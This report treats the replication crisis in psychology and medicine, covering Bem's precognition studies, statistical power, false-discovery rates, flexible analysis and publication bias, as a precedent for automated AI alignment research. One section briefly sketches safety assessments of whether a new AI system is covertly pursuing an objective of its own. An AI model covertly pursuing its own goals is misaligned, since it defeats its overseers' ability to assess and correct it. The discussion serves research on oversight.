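# The replication crisis as a precedent for fields filling with undetected false findings

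## What replication is and how the crisis came to light

In the early 2010s, researchers began using the term "replication crisis" for a problem in their own fields. When they repeated published studies with new data, they could not replicate many of the results. These studies had passed peer review, and other researchers had cited them, taught them and built on them, in some cases for decades. Psychology and medicine drew most of the attention, but economics, political science, marketing and other fields have the same problem.

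The most awkward case of the period was *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), in which Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In the first experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen in each of 36 trials and clicked the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the click, so guesses should be right 50% of the time. The students were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures and 49.8% for all the others. Eight of the nine experiments gave a positive result by the usual statistical test, and the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, one of the field's leading journals, published the paper after four reviewers approved it. Bem had deliberately used simple, familiar procedures because,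 in his experience, unfamiliar ones made readers trust such findings less.

In *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, LeBel and Peters (2011) treated Bem's paper as a test of the discipline rather than an anomaly. They pointed out that his methods and reporting met or exceeded the accepted standards, so psychologists had to revise either their beliefs about time and causality or their confidence in those standards. LeBel and Peters thought it made more sense to doubt the standards. If ordinary good practice could support a claim that is almost certainly impossible, it could also support many false claims that sounded reasonable, and nobody would have had a reason to check those.

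### The basic terms

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Bem's first precognition experiment had a p-value of 0.01, so if nobody can sense the future, about one such experiment in a hundred would still show a hit rate that high. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a statistically significant result when there is no effect. If precognition does not exist, Bem's eight statistically significant results were all false positives.

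Effect size is how large a difference or relation is, on a scale that lets readers compare studies. Psychologists often use d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. In the curtain experiment d was 0.25, so the average student beat chance by a quarter of a standard deviation. By the design Bem describes, that comes to fewer than 50 more hits than chance would give in about 1,560 trials. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Bem chose 100 participants because that number gives 80% power for a true effect of 0.25, which leaves a one in five chance of missing the effect.

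The false-discovery rate is the share of significant results in a literature that are false positives. If a journal prints 100 significant results and 30 of them report effects that do not exist, the rate is 30%. People easily confuse this rate with the 5% significance threshold, but the two can differ greatly. In a field studying an effect that does not exist, every significant result is a false positive, so the rate is 100% however strict the threshold.

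There are also three ways to check a result. Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers, for example by counting the hits in Bem's data file to see whether they come to 53.1%. Testing robustness means checking whether the result survives other defensible analyses of the same data, as Bem did in two of his experiments by trying different cut-offs for extreme values. Replication means testing the same claim with new or independent data, as when another laboratory recruits new students and repeats the curtain experiment. A result that came from a lucky sample can pass the first two checks because both reuse that sample, so it takes a replication to expose it.

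### Warnings from 1959 to 1967

Psychologists and statisticians had described most of what went wrong about half a century before 2011. Sterling (1959) explained in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences* how a literature could fill with errors without any researcher acting improperly. Journals in fields that rely on significance tests tend not to publish non-significant results, so other researchers, unaware of the failed attempts, test the same idea again. Eventually one of them gets a significant result by chance, and it is published. Because independent replication is rare, the error goes uncorrected. Sterling concluded that such a literature might consist in substantial part of false conclusions.

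Three years later the psychologist Jacob Cohen calculated the statistical power of the studies in the 1960 volume of the Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology, meaning their chance of detecting an effect that exists. Cohen (1992) later recalled that the average power for medium-sized effects was .48, so on average the studies were about as likely to miss such an effect as to find it.

Paul Meehl, a past president of the American Psychological Association, argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that more precise measurement makes psychological theories easier to confirm. In psychology, he wrote, the hypothesis of no difference is almost never exactly true, because nearly everything about people is at least faintly related to everything else. He and David Lykken were analysing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, and 91% of the pairings among 45 miscellaneous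 variables, including birth order and interest in woodworking, were statistically significant. If a theory with no merit predicts that one group will score higher than another, a precise enough study will find a significant difference, and it will be in the predicted direction about half the time. Meehl compared such a success to that of a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April, in a month when it rains every other day. In physics, a theory usually predicts a particular number, so better measurement makes the test harder to pass by narrowing the range of results consistent with the theory.

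The differences behind Meehl's empty confirmations are real, so the confirmations are not strictly false positives, but they give the theory almost no support. Larger samples fix the low power Cohen complained about, but they make Meehl's problem worse unless researchers predict something more exact than the direction of a difference.

Meehl went on to describe how a theory could survive a failed prediction unharmed. The researcher blames some auxiliary assumption, builds the next experiment around it, and repeats this until he has a long list of publications but has added hardly anything to knowledge. LeBel and Peters found that researchers could still explain away failures in this way 44 years later. When a variation on a successful experiment fails, the researcher blames the variation, dismisses the study as a flawed pilot, and puts it in the file drawer, the store of results that researchers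 obtained but never published. Bem devoted a section of his own paper to this problem and disclosed several discarded findings, including a small experiment with results at chance, although journals did not require even this much disclosure.

Warnings in well-read journals changed very little. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect*, resurveyed the journal Cohen had studied and found that power had not risen in 24 years. They concluded that his work had had no long-term impact. Rossi (1990), in *Statistical Power of Psychological Research*, calculated power for 6,155 tests in 221 articles from 1982 and got .57 for medium effects and .17 for small ones. He already connected those figures with false positives and failed replications. Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995), in *Publication Decisions Revisited*, found that published results in 11 major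 journals still misrepresented the research scientists had done. Meehl suspected that most behavioural scientists either did not know his point or systematically ignored it. Some may have read his paper and missed the point. A contributor to Columbia University's statistics blog admitted in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (January 2026) to missing it on earlier readings, although Meehl had put it in italics in his first paragraph.

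### From argument to failed replications

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis's 2005 essay *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* gave a formula relating the share of false findings to statistical power, bias and the odds that a tested idea is true. It reached far more readers than Sterling had, but its argument was still theoretical. Concrete evidence followed in 2011 and 2012. Bem's paper appeared, and other researchers showed that ordinary freedom in collecting and analysing data could produce statistically significant results almost at will. Scientists at the drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could not confirm most of the laboratory findings they had tried to build on. Two teams failed to replicate a famous experiment in which students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

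A larger effort followed in 2015, when a collaboration coordinated by the psychologist Brian Nosek published its repeats of 100 psychology studies. Well under half succeeded by the usual test. The most recent large result came in April 2026, when Tyner and colleagues (2026) reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that a little over half of 274 claims from 54 journals replicated in new tests. The work was part of SCORE, a seven-year programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The New York Times (2026) reported that the programme's first purpose was to build AI systems that could predict which studies would replicate.

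About 50 years passed between the diagnosis and any organised response. This may be partly because replications were harder to run and share before cheap computing and online publication. But Sterling, Cohen and Meehl had also argued from the way researchers worked, and a psychologist could accept their general argument while still believing every finding in the textbook. That became harder once there was a list of specific findings that had failed to replicate.

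### What "failed to replicate" can mean

A replication can fail because the original result was false, because the effect is real but much smaller than the original study reported, because the replicators made a mistake, or because the conditions differed in some way that matters. One failure is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, and the attempts to repeat Bem's work show what more is needed.

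*Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reports attempts to repeat Bem's ninth experiment at three British universities. Participants see 48 words, type all they can recall, and only then practise a random half of the list. Bem had reported that they recalled more of the words they were about to practise. This was his largest effect (d = 0.42), and he had named it as one of the easiest to repeat, but it rested on 50 participants, although he gives 100 as his minimum. The three teams registered their plans in advance, tested 50 people each, and found no such effect. The combined p-value was .83, and participants recalled slightly more of the words they would not practise.

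A mistake by the replicators is unlikely to explain their null result. They used Bem's software and fixed a weakness in his procedure by having raters correct misspelt words without knowing which list each word came from. Bem had warned that a sceptical experimenter might be more likely to get a null result, so in two of the three laboratories assistants or a student ran the sessions. Sceptics and believers, including Bem, later ran a joint test that also found no effect, according to a 2023 note on the blog post *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018).

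Changed conditions are harder to rule out as an explanation, because no replication matches the original exactly. The British teams replaced five American words, such as "pantyhose" with "tights", and some of their participants may have read about Bem's work in the press. Ritchie and colleagues replied that having read about the work could not help anyone guess a random selection the computer had not yet made. In a later meta-analysis of 90 experiments, also titled *Feeling the future*, Bem and colleagues stressed that the recall task differs from the other designs, which call for quick judgements. On that view, its failure need not count against the rest. Defenders of less exotic findings argue similarly, and sometimes they are right. According to the blog post *Score* (2026), the SCORE researchers list small differences in procedure among the reasons for their failed replications, along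 with honest mistakes and poor reporting.

If a published effect is exaggerated, a replication needs a large sample to detect the true one. With 150 participants in total, Ritchie and colleagues had 99.92% power to detect an effect of the size Bem reported. If the true effect had been 0.1, about a quarter of that size, they would have had roughly a one in three chance of a significant result. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025) reports a large enough test of the curtain experiment, in three studies with 26,483 participants. The first study did not find Bem's effect, but an exploratory analysis found a hit rate slightly below chance. The second confirmed that reversed result under a plan fixed in advance, with a hit rate of 49.65% and a p-value of .013. The third, with 217,800 trials, found a hit rate of 50.07%, consistent with chance. These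 results rule out a hit rate anywhere near Bem's 53.1%, and they also show that a successful replication can be a fluke.

That leaves a false original finding as by far the best explanation. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts to replicate Bem's paper, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Most findings that fail to replicate have been retested only once, so it remains unclear whether the effect is absent or exaggerated. This report therefore uses "false finding" to mean a published claim of an effect that either does not exist or is far smaller than reported.

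### Automated alignment research

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and of finding out whether they do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, frames the question as whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals". An automated alignment research pipeline would hand most of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments, analyse the data and write up the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how one might run. Many copies of the current agent work with human researchers to study the next, more capable one. At first the agents build test environments, run experiments and check other models' outputs for misbehaviour, while people choose the questions and weigh the evidence. Later the agents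 also propose the research directions and the measures, and people act more like a funding body reading reports on its grants. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research to judge how likely the new system is to be safe. In this sketch, that means how likely it is that the system is not covertly pursuing an objective of its own. If the assessment is favourable enough, the developers deploy the new agent, and it helps assess its successor.

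Alignment invites comparison with psychology and medicine because its researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. They cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge what these imply, much as a psychologist reasons from button presses to a theory of the mind. AI agents could produce many such studies, which could leave alignment where psychology was in 2011, with a large stock of plausible studies and few checks on them. Bowkis and colleagues name psychology as a field where further research corrects mistakes less well than in physics. They argue that alignment is in a worse position still, because developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

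## How weak studies and flexible analysis produce false positives

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates how far the false-discovery rate can rise above the 5% significance threshold. Its formula follows from a simple count.

### Counting false positives among 1,000 hypotheses

Suppose researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With a significance threshold of 0.05, 5% of the 900 false hypotheses give a significant result by chance, which makes 45 false positives. The number of true positives depends on power, the probability of detecting a real effect. At 35% power, the researchers detect 35 of the 100 real effects, so 45 of their 80 significant results (56%) are false. If power rises to 80%, they detect 80 real effects, and the same 45 false positives make up 36% of the significant results.

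Dividing both counts by the number of false hypotheses gives the general formula:

share of significant results that are true = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

The false-discovery rate is 1 minus this share. A significant result is more likely true than false only when (1 − β)R exceeds α. If one hypothesis in ten is true and α is 0.05, power must exceed 45%.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the relation more simply. The odds that a hypothesis is true after a significant result equal the odds before the study, R, multiplied by (1 − β)/α. At 35% power and α = 0.05, the multiplier is 7, so a significant result moves the odds from 1:9 to 7:9. That is a fair amount of evidence, but the hypothesis was unlikely enough beforehand that it is still more likely to be false than true.

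So far the researchers have made only chance errors, but Ioannidis also adds a bias term, u. This is the proportion of analyses that should have come out non-significant but that researchers report as significant because of choices in design, analysis or presentation. If u is 0.2 and power is 35%, bias turns 13 of the 65 real effects that researchers would otherwise have missed into positive results, raising the true positives from 35 to 48. It also turns 171 of the 855 results that would have been correct nulls into false positives, raising the false positives from 45 to 216. As a result, 82% of the significant results are false.

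| Power | Bias (u) | True positives | False positives | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 35 | 45 | 56% |
| 80% | 0 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 35% | 0.2 | 48 | 216 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 84 | 216 | 72% |

In the formula, bias adds uβR to the true positives and u(1 − α) to the false ones. Extra power helps much less once bias is present, because most of the hypotheses are false and so bias adds far more false positives than true ones.

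Ioannidis estimated that a positive result from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working. For a well-powered exploratory study of disease risks, where about one in ten tested relations is real, his estimate was 20%. For searches through tens of thousands of genes, it was about 0.1%. The claim in his title that most published research findings are false therefore depends on a judgement that much published research resembles the weaker types.

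### How much power real studies have

Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, extracted 26,841 statistical tests from 3,801 papers in 18 psychology, neuroscience and medical journals. They calculated each test's power to detect effects that psychologists conventionally call small (d = 0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8), and compared the results with the older surveys by Cohen, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, and Rossi. These are the medians:

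| Survey | Small effect | Medium effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, 1962 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1989 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Rossi, 1990 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Psychology journals, 2011–2014 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Cognitive neuroscience journals, 2011–2014 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The 35% power in the worked example falls between the usual power for small effects and for medium ones. Over 50 years, the power of psychology studies to detect medium effects rose somewhat, but their power to detect small effects did not. Studies in cognitive neuroscience, which examines the brain processes behind thought and often uses expensive scanners on few participants, had less power than the psychology studies Cohen surveyed. The search was automated, so the figures mix each paper's main tests with its trivial ones.

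These surveys assume an effect size. Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013), in *Power failure*, instead took the pooled estimate from each of 49 neuroscience meta-analyses as the true effect and calculated the studies' power to detect it. Median power was 21%. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalyzed all 730 studies in that sample and found a similar median, 23%, but power varied widely. The median was 11% for candidate-gene studies, which test a few gene variants chosen in advance, and 50% for psychology studies.

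When Nord and colleagues left out the meta-analyses that had found no effect, the overall median power rose to 30%. A study of an effect close to zero has close to 5% power however well it is designed, so some of the lowest figures may reflect the absence of an effect more than bad planning. In the other direction, pooled estimates from published studies tend to be too high, which makes the studies look more powerful than they were.

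### Why weak studies exaggerate real effects

Low statistical power also exaggerates real effects in the studies that detect them. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.3 and a study has 20 people in each of two groups. The difference reaches significance only if the observed d is about 0.64 or more. Estimates from repeated studies would scatter around 0.3, so a study that measured the effect exactly would miss significance, and those that reached it would, by chance, have more than doubled the effect. This can happen even when researchers do nothing wrong, and if journals publish mainly significant results, readers see mainly the inflated estimates.

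The lower a study's power, the more its significant results exaggerate the true effect on average. If estimates are normally distributed around the true effect, the average significant result is about 1.1 times the true effect at 80% power, about 1.7 times at 35%, and more than double at the 21% that Button and colleagues found. So many of the 35 true positives in the worked example seriously overstate the effect. Szucs and Ioannidis found a median effect of 0.93 among significant results and 0.24 among non-significant ones. Part of that gap would exist without any exaggeration, because larger effects are easier to detect, but samples this small would widen it considerably.

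A replication planned around such an estimate will be too small. A second team planning for 80% power with the reported d of 0.64 will recruit about 40 people per group. If the true effect is 0.3, the team will have roughly a one in four chance of a significant result. It would have needed about 175 people per group for 80% power.

### How flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate

Ioannidis's bias term covers many practices, most of which give a hypothesis several chances to succeed. If a researcher runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 23% for five tests, 51% for 14 and 64% for 20, whether a person or a research agent runs them.

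Different analyses of one data set overlap, so the formula overstates their combined effect. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured that effect by simulation in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). For each kind of flexibility a researcher might have, they generated 15,000 random data sets with no real effect, usually with two conditions of 20 participants each, and counted how often the researcher could find at least one p-value below 0.05.

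Measuring several outcomes gives a researcher more chances of a false positive. For example, a researcher might record both how much people like a product and what they would pay for it, then test each measure and the average of the two. If the two measures are moderately correlated, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Three independent tests would raise it to 14%.

In optional stopping, the researcher tests 20 people per condition, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise adds 10 more per condition and tests again. That one extra test raised the false-positive rate to 7.7%. A researcher who starts with 10 people per condition and tests again each time one more is added to each, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. This happens because the p-value drifts up and down as data come in, and a researcher who stops the first time it falls below 0.05 never sees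 it rise again. Many researchers had nonetheless told Simmons and colleagues that the practice was close to harmless.

When researchers could decide after seeing the results whether to adjust for gender or let the effect differ between men and women, the false-positive rate was 11.7%. When they ran three conditions and reported whichever comparison was statistically significant, it was 12.6%.

The simulation did not cover decisions about which data to exclude, but Simmons and colleagues looked at how about 30 articles in a leading journal handled extreme reaction times. Some researchers dropped responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used 150, 200 or 300. The cut-offs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs can be reasonable, so a researcher can always defend whichever one happens to give a significant result.

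In the simulations, using all four freedoms together produced a false positive 61% of the time. At that rate, the worked example would have about 546 false positives instead of 45.

Simmons and colleagues also ran two real experiments to show what such flexibility could produce. In the second, 20 students listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track, and gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of .040. Every statement in the report of the experiment was true, but the report omitted the choices about data collection and analysis that had produced the result.

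These simulations help to judge whether u = 0.2, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 24%, is reasonable. Two outcomes plus one extra look at the data gave a rate of 14%, and adding the choices about gender raised it to 31%, so three modest kinds of flexibility are enough to exceed 24%.

According to Simmons and colleagues, about 70% of behavioural scientists surveyed by John, Loewenstein and Prelec admitted to having used interim results to decide when to stop collecting data, though the figure doesn't show how often each of them did it. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn wrote that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. They recalled that everyone knew this was wrong, but thought of it as wrong in the way jaywalking is.

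Flexible analysis also explains how psychologists could run such weak studies for decades and still publish successes. At 35% power, the chance that five studies of a real effect all produce significant results is about one in 200. Simmons and colleagues therefore came to see a run of successes from underpowered studies as a sign of flexible analysis. They also regretted their earlier advice to collect at least 20 people per condition, which is too few to show reliably that men weigh more than women. Of 23 empirical articles that cited the 2011 paper for its recommendations on disclosure, only four cited it for full disclosure. The most common reason for citing it was to justify having just over 20 people per condition.

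### One data set, many defensible analyses

Simmons and colleagues blamed these practices on real ambiguity about the right analysis, rather than on cheating. When researchers also want to find something, the choice that helps them can look like the correct one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that this problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. She might look at her reaction times, see a few very slow responses and sensibly remove them. With different data she would have kept them, or split the sample by gender, and that would have seemed just as sensible. Her 5% error rate holds only if she would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. The rate is therefore wrong, even though she tried nothing else and can honestly deny having searched for significance.

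*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), published in April 2026, is the largest test of how much such choices matter. It covers 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, drawn from the SCORE programme's collection. For each study, at least five researchers tested one claim using the original data, each choosing the analysis they thought best. In all, 457 researchers carried out 504 reanalyses.

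Only 34% of the effect sizes the reanalysts obtained fell within 0.05 d of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20 d. Their conclusions matched more often. In 74% of the reanalyses the researcher reached the original conclusion, in 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and in 2% found the opposite effect. Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Claims from experiments were more robust to reanalysis than claims from observational data, but results were no closer together when samples were larger or researchers rated their own statistical expertise higher.

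Disagreement between reanalysts does not make the original claim false, and some reanalysts may have made poor choices. The project also had biases in both directions. The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have pulled them towards its method, and Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose numbers they could not reproduce. But some reanalysts may have enjoyed finding something new. They did not need a significant result, as the original authors did, and their estimates tended to be smaller, with a mean d of 0.49 against 0.73. The original authors may have leaned towards analyses that favoured their claims, although a lean towards small effects among the reanalysts would produce the same gap.

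Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration, in which researchers record their analysis plan before seeing the data, to reduce that gap. They do not expect it to reduce the spread much, because a plan fixes one defensible analysis and leaves the others untried.

### Objections to Ioannidis's model

Critics objected more to the model's inputs than to its arithmetic. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, argued that nobody can know how many hypotheses in a field are true, so a conclusion that depends on that number begs the question. The conclusion does depend heavily on it. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, only 12.5% of significant results would be false at 35% power with no bias, and a third would be false with u = 0.2.

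Ioannidis granted that such assumptions would be quite subjective, but argued that researchers should make them anyway because a p-value means little without them. Szucs and Ioannidis later cited a reanalysis of the 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. The reanalysis suggested that there were about 13 false hypotheses for every true one. That ratio is less favourable than the one in the worked example, though it comes from psychology alone.

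Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called Ioannidis's supposed proof that most are false partly circular. His model gave findings a better than 50% chance of being true only for types of study where he had assumed at least a 50% chance at the start. Goodman and Greenland blamed the model for treating every significant result as merely below 0.05, even if the p-value was 0.001, and for including a bias term that drastically weakens the evidence even at its lowest setting, 10%.

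In *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis pointed out that the formulas accept any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He defended the bias term, u, by showing that even if studies made no chance errors, the share of true findings could not exceed 1 − u/(R + u). In the worked example with u = 0.2, that ceiling is 36%. To get above 50%, researchers would have to reduce u below R, which is 0.11 in this example.

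Goodman and Greenland are partly right about the bias term, u. A fixed u implies that bias produces a p-value of 0.001 as easily as one of 0.04, but the simulation by Simmons and colleagues suggests otherwise. Combining all four freedoms pushed the p-value below 0.05 in 61% of samples, but below 0.01 in only 21.5%. A very small p-value therefore deserves more trust than the model implies. The criticism is much weaker for results just under the 0.05 threshold, which are common.

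Goodman and Greenland also disputed Ioannidis's claim that findings in "hot" fields, where many teams chase the same question, are less likely to be true. They disagreed because Goodman and Greenland counted every team's positive results, while Ioannidis counted an effect as found if at least one team reported it. If ten teams each test all 1,000 hypotheses at 35% power without bias, together they get 350 true positives and 450 false ones. The false share stays at 56%, as Goodman and Greenland said it should. But at least one team will get a significant result for about 99 of the true hypotheses and 361 of the false ones. If readers hear only about these successes, 79% of the effects they hear about do not exist. Ioannidis accepted that many teams lead to real progress when all their results are available.

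Another objection is that hypotheses are not simply true or false. Meehl had already argued that hardly any difference between groups is exactly zero, and real effects come in all sizes. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) rebuilt the model with effects spread along a continuous scale and counted a finding as true if the real effect was larger than d = 0.5. The estimate for the good randomised trial fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the distribution of effects they assumed, and the estimate for exploratory studies of disease risks stayed between 17% and 20%. The pattern therefore does not depend on the true-or-false simplification. They did keep the pessimistic assumptions that journals publish only significant results and that nobody replicates anything.

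Dropping the last assumption changes the results considerably, as the title of Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, suggests. If independent, unbiased teams retest the 80 significant results from the unbiased example, again at 35% power, about 12 true findings and two false ones will be significant again. The false share falls from 56% of the original results to 16% of those confirmed twice. If both rounds have a bias of 0.2, however, about 69% of the twice-confirmed findings are still false.

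## Publication bias and the file drawer

Retesting exposes false positives only if readers hear about the retests that fail, and often they don't. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. In *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the worst case, in which journals hold the 5% of studies that came out significant by chance and file drawers hold the other 95%.

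### Where null results disappear

A null result can go unpublished because the researcher never writes it up, writes a paper but doesn't submit it, or submits it and has it rejected. Even in a published paper, the researcher can obscure a null result by focusing on another outcome that was significant. These cases are hard to count because normally nobody has a list of all the studies that researchers ran.

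In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 experiments run from 2002 to 2012 through TESS, a US programme in which social scientists compete to run survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers reject more than three-quarters of proposals, and the programme requires adequate statistical power, so its null results did not come from tiny or careless studies. The team searched for papers from each experiment, emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none, and classed each result by how far the researchers said it supported their hypotheses.

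| Result | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

Journals published about 21% of the null results, compared with 62% of the strong ones. Of the 38 unpublished null results, 31 were never written up, so editors had no chance to reject them. Among the results that were written up, journals published 59% of the null ones and 64% of the strong ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. But only 17 null results were written up, so a moderate bias among editors could easily go undetected.

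Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Editors may therefore shape the literature without rejecting much, because authors who expect null results to be rejected will not submit them, even to fair editors. Franco and colleagues cite several studies of medical journals and conferences that found little or no editorial bias against null results. But Coursol and Wagner (1986), in *Effect of Positive Findings on Submission and Acceptance Rates*, found a clear difference in counselling psychology, where journals accepted 80% of 106 papers with significant results and half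 of 28 papers without them.

Researchers also leave null results out of the papers they publish. Franco and colleagues compared political scientists' questionnaires with the resulting articles and found that the researchers had measured 8.7 outcomes on average but reported 5.5. A reader of such an article cannot tell how many outcomes the researchers used to test the hypothesis.

### How many published results are positive

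In 1959, Sterling counted the results in four psychology journals and found that 97% of the articles that used significance tests reported a significant result. Researchers could not reach that rate just by choosing true hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share of significant results would only match the power of the studies, which is typically about 60% for medium-sized effects in recent psychology papers.

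The share of positive results varies by field. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, read 2,434 papers from all disciplines and recorded whether each one reported full or partial support for its hypothesis. The odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry than in space science. Fanelli had predicted this, reasoning that researchers in "softer" fields, where data and theory constrain conclusions less, have more room for bias. But fields also differ in how often their hypotheses are true and how precisely they can measure, so the ranking alone does not prove his explanation.

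In a later count of 4,656 papers, Fanelli found that the share with positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* points out that the absolute number of negative results did not fall. The share rose because the number of positive results grew faster.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology articles and 71 registered reports. A journal accepts a registered report based on its question and method before anyone knows the results, so neither authors nor editors can choose what to publish based on the outcome. Researchers reported support for the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

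Some of this gap probably has other causes. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original result, but even among the others, only about half of the hypotheses were supported. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas. Registered reports restrict both flexible analysis and selective publication, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, differences in the choice of hypothesis seem unlikely to explain most of the 52-percentage-point gap.

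### The antidepressant trials

Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and fix the main outcome and the analysis in advance. Afterwards they submit the results, including the raw data, whether or not the drug worked. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to find trial results that were never published.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used FDA files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article matching each trial. The FDA had called some trials "questionable", mostly because the drug failed on the main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

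| FDA verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read everything in the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. In the regulator's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were successful. Eleven of those 48 apparent successes had missed significance on their planned main outcome. In nine of the 11 articles, the authors left that outcome out, and in the other two they gave more prominence to a more favourable result.

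The average effect size, on a scale close to d, was 0.31 in the FDA data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. For the published trials alone, the FDA data give an average of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference came from leaving trials out, and 0.04 from the way authors presented the trials they did publish. All 12 drugs had larger effects in the journals than in the FDA data, by between 11% and 69%.

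All 12 antidepressants also beat placebo in the FDA data, so the published articles had exaggerated real effects. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They probably also counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published openly as failures, six were not published, and two were published only in a joint article, which reported a positive headline result after pooling the two trials and changing how patients who dropped out were handled. When Turner and colleagues pooled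 the results of the planned analyses instead, the effect size was 0.10 (p = .27).

The share of failed trials reported openly had risen to 47%, from 8% in the 2008 count, or 11% by the slightly different count in the 2022 paper. The inflation of the average effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it vanished when Turner and colleagues included only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. In the years between the two groups of drugs, journals had begun to require advance registration and Congress had made it law, which probably helped. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have helped too. But the sample is small, and all the hidden or disguised trials concerned two of the four drugs, so a change of habits at one or two companies could have moved the figures a good deal.

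### Why pooling studies does not remove the bias

Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces chance error, but if the published estimates are inflated, the average is inflated too, and adding more such estimates makes it look more precise without correcting it.

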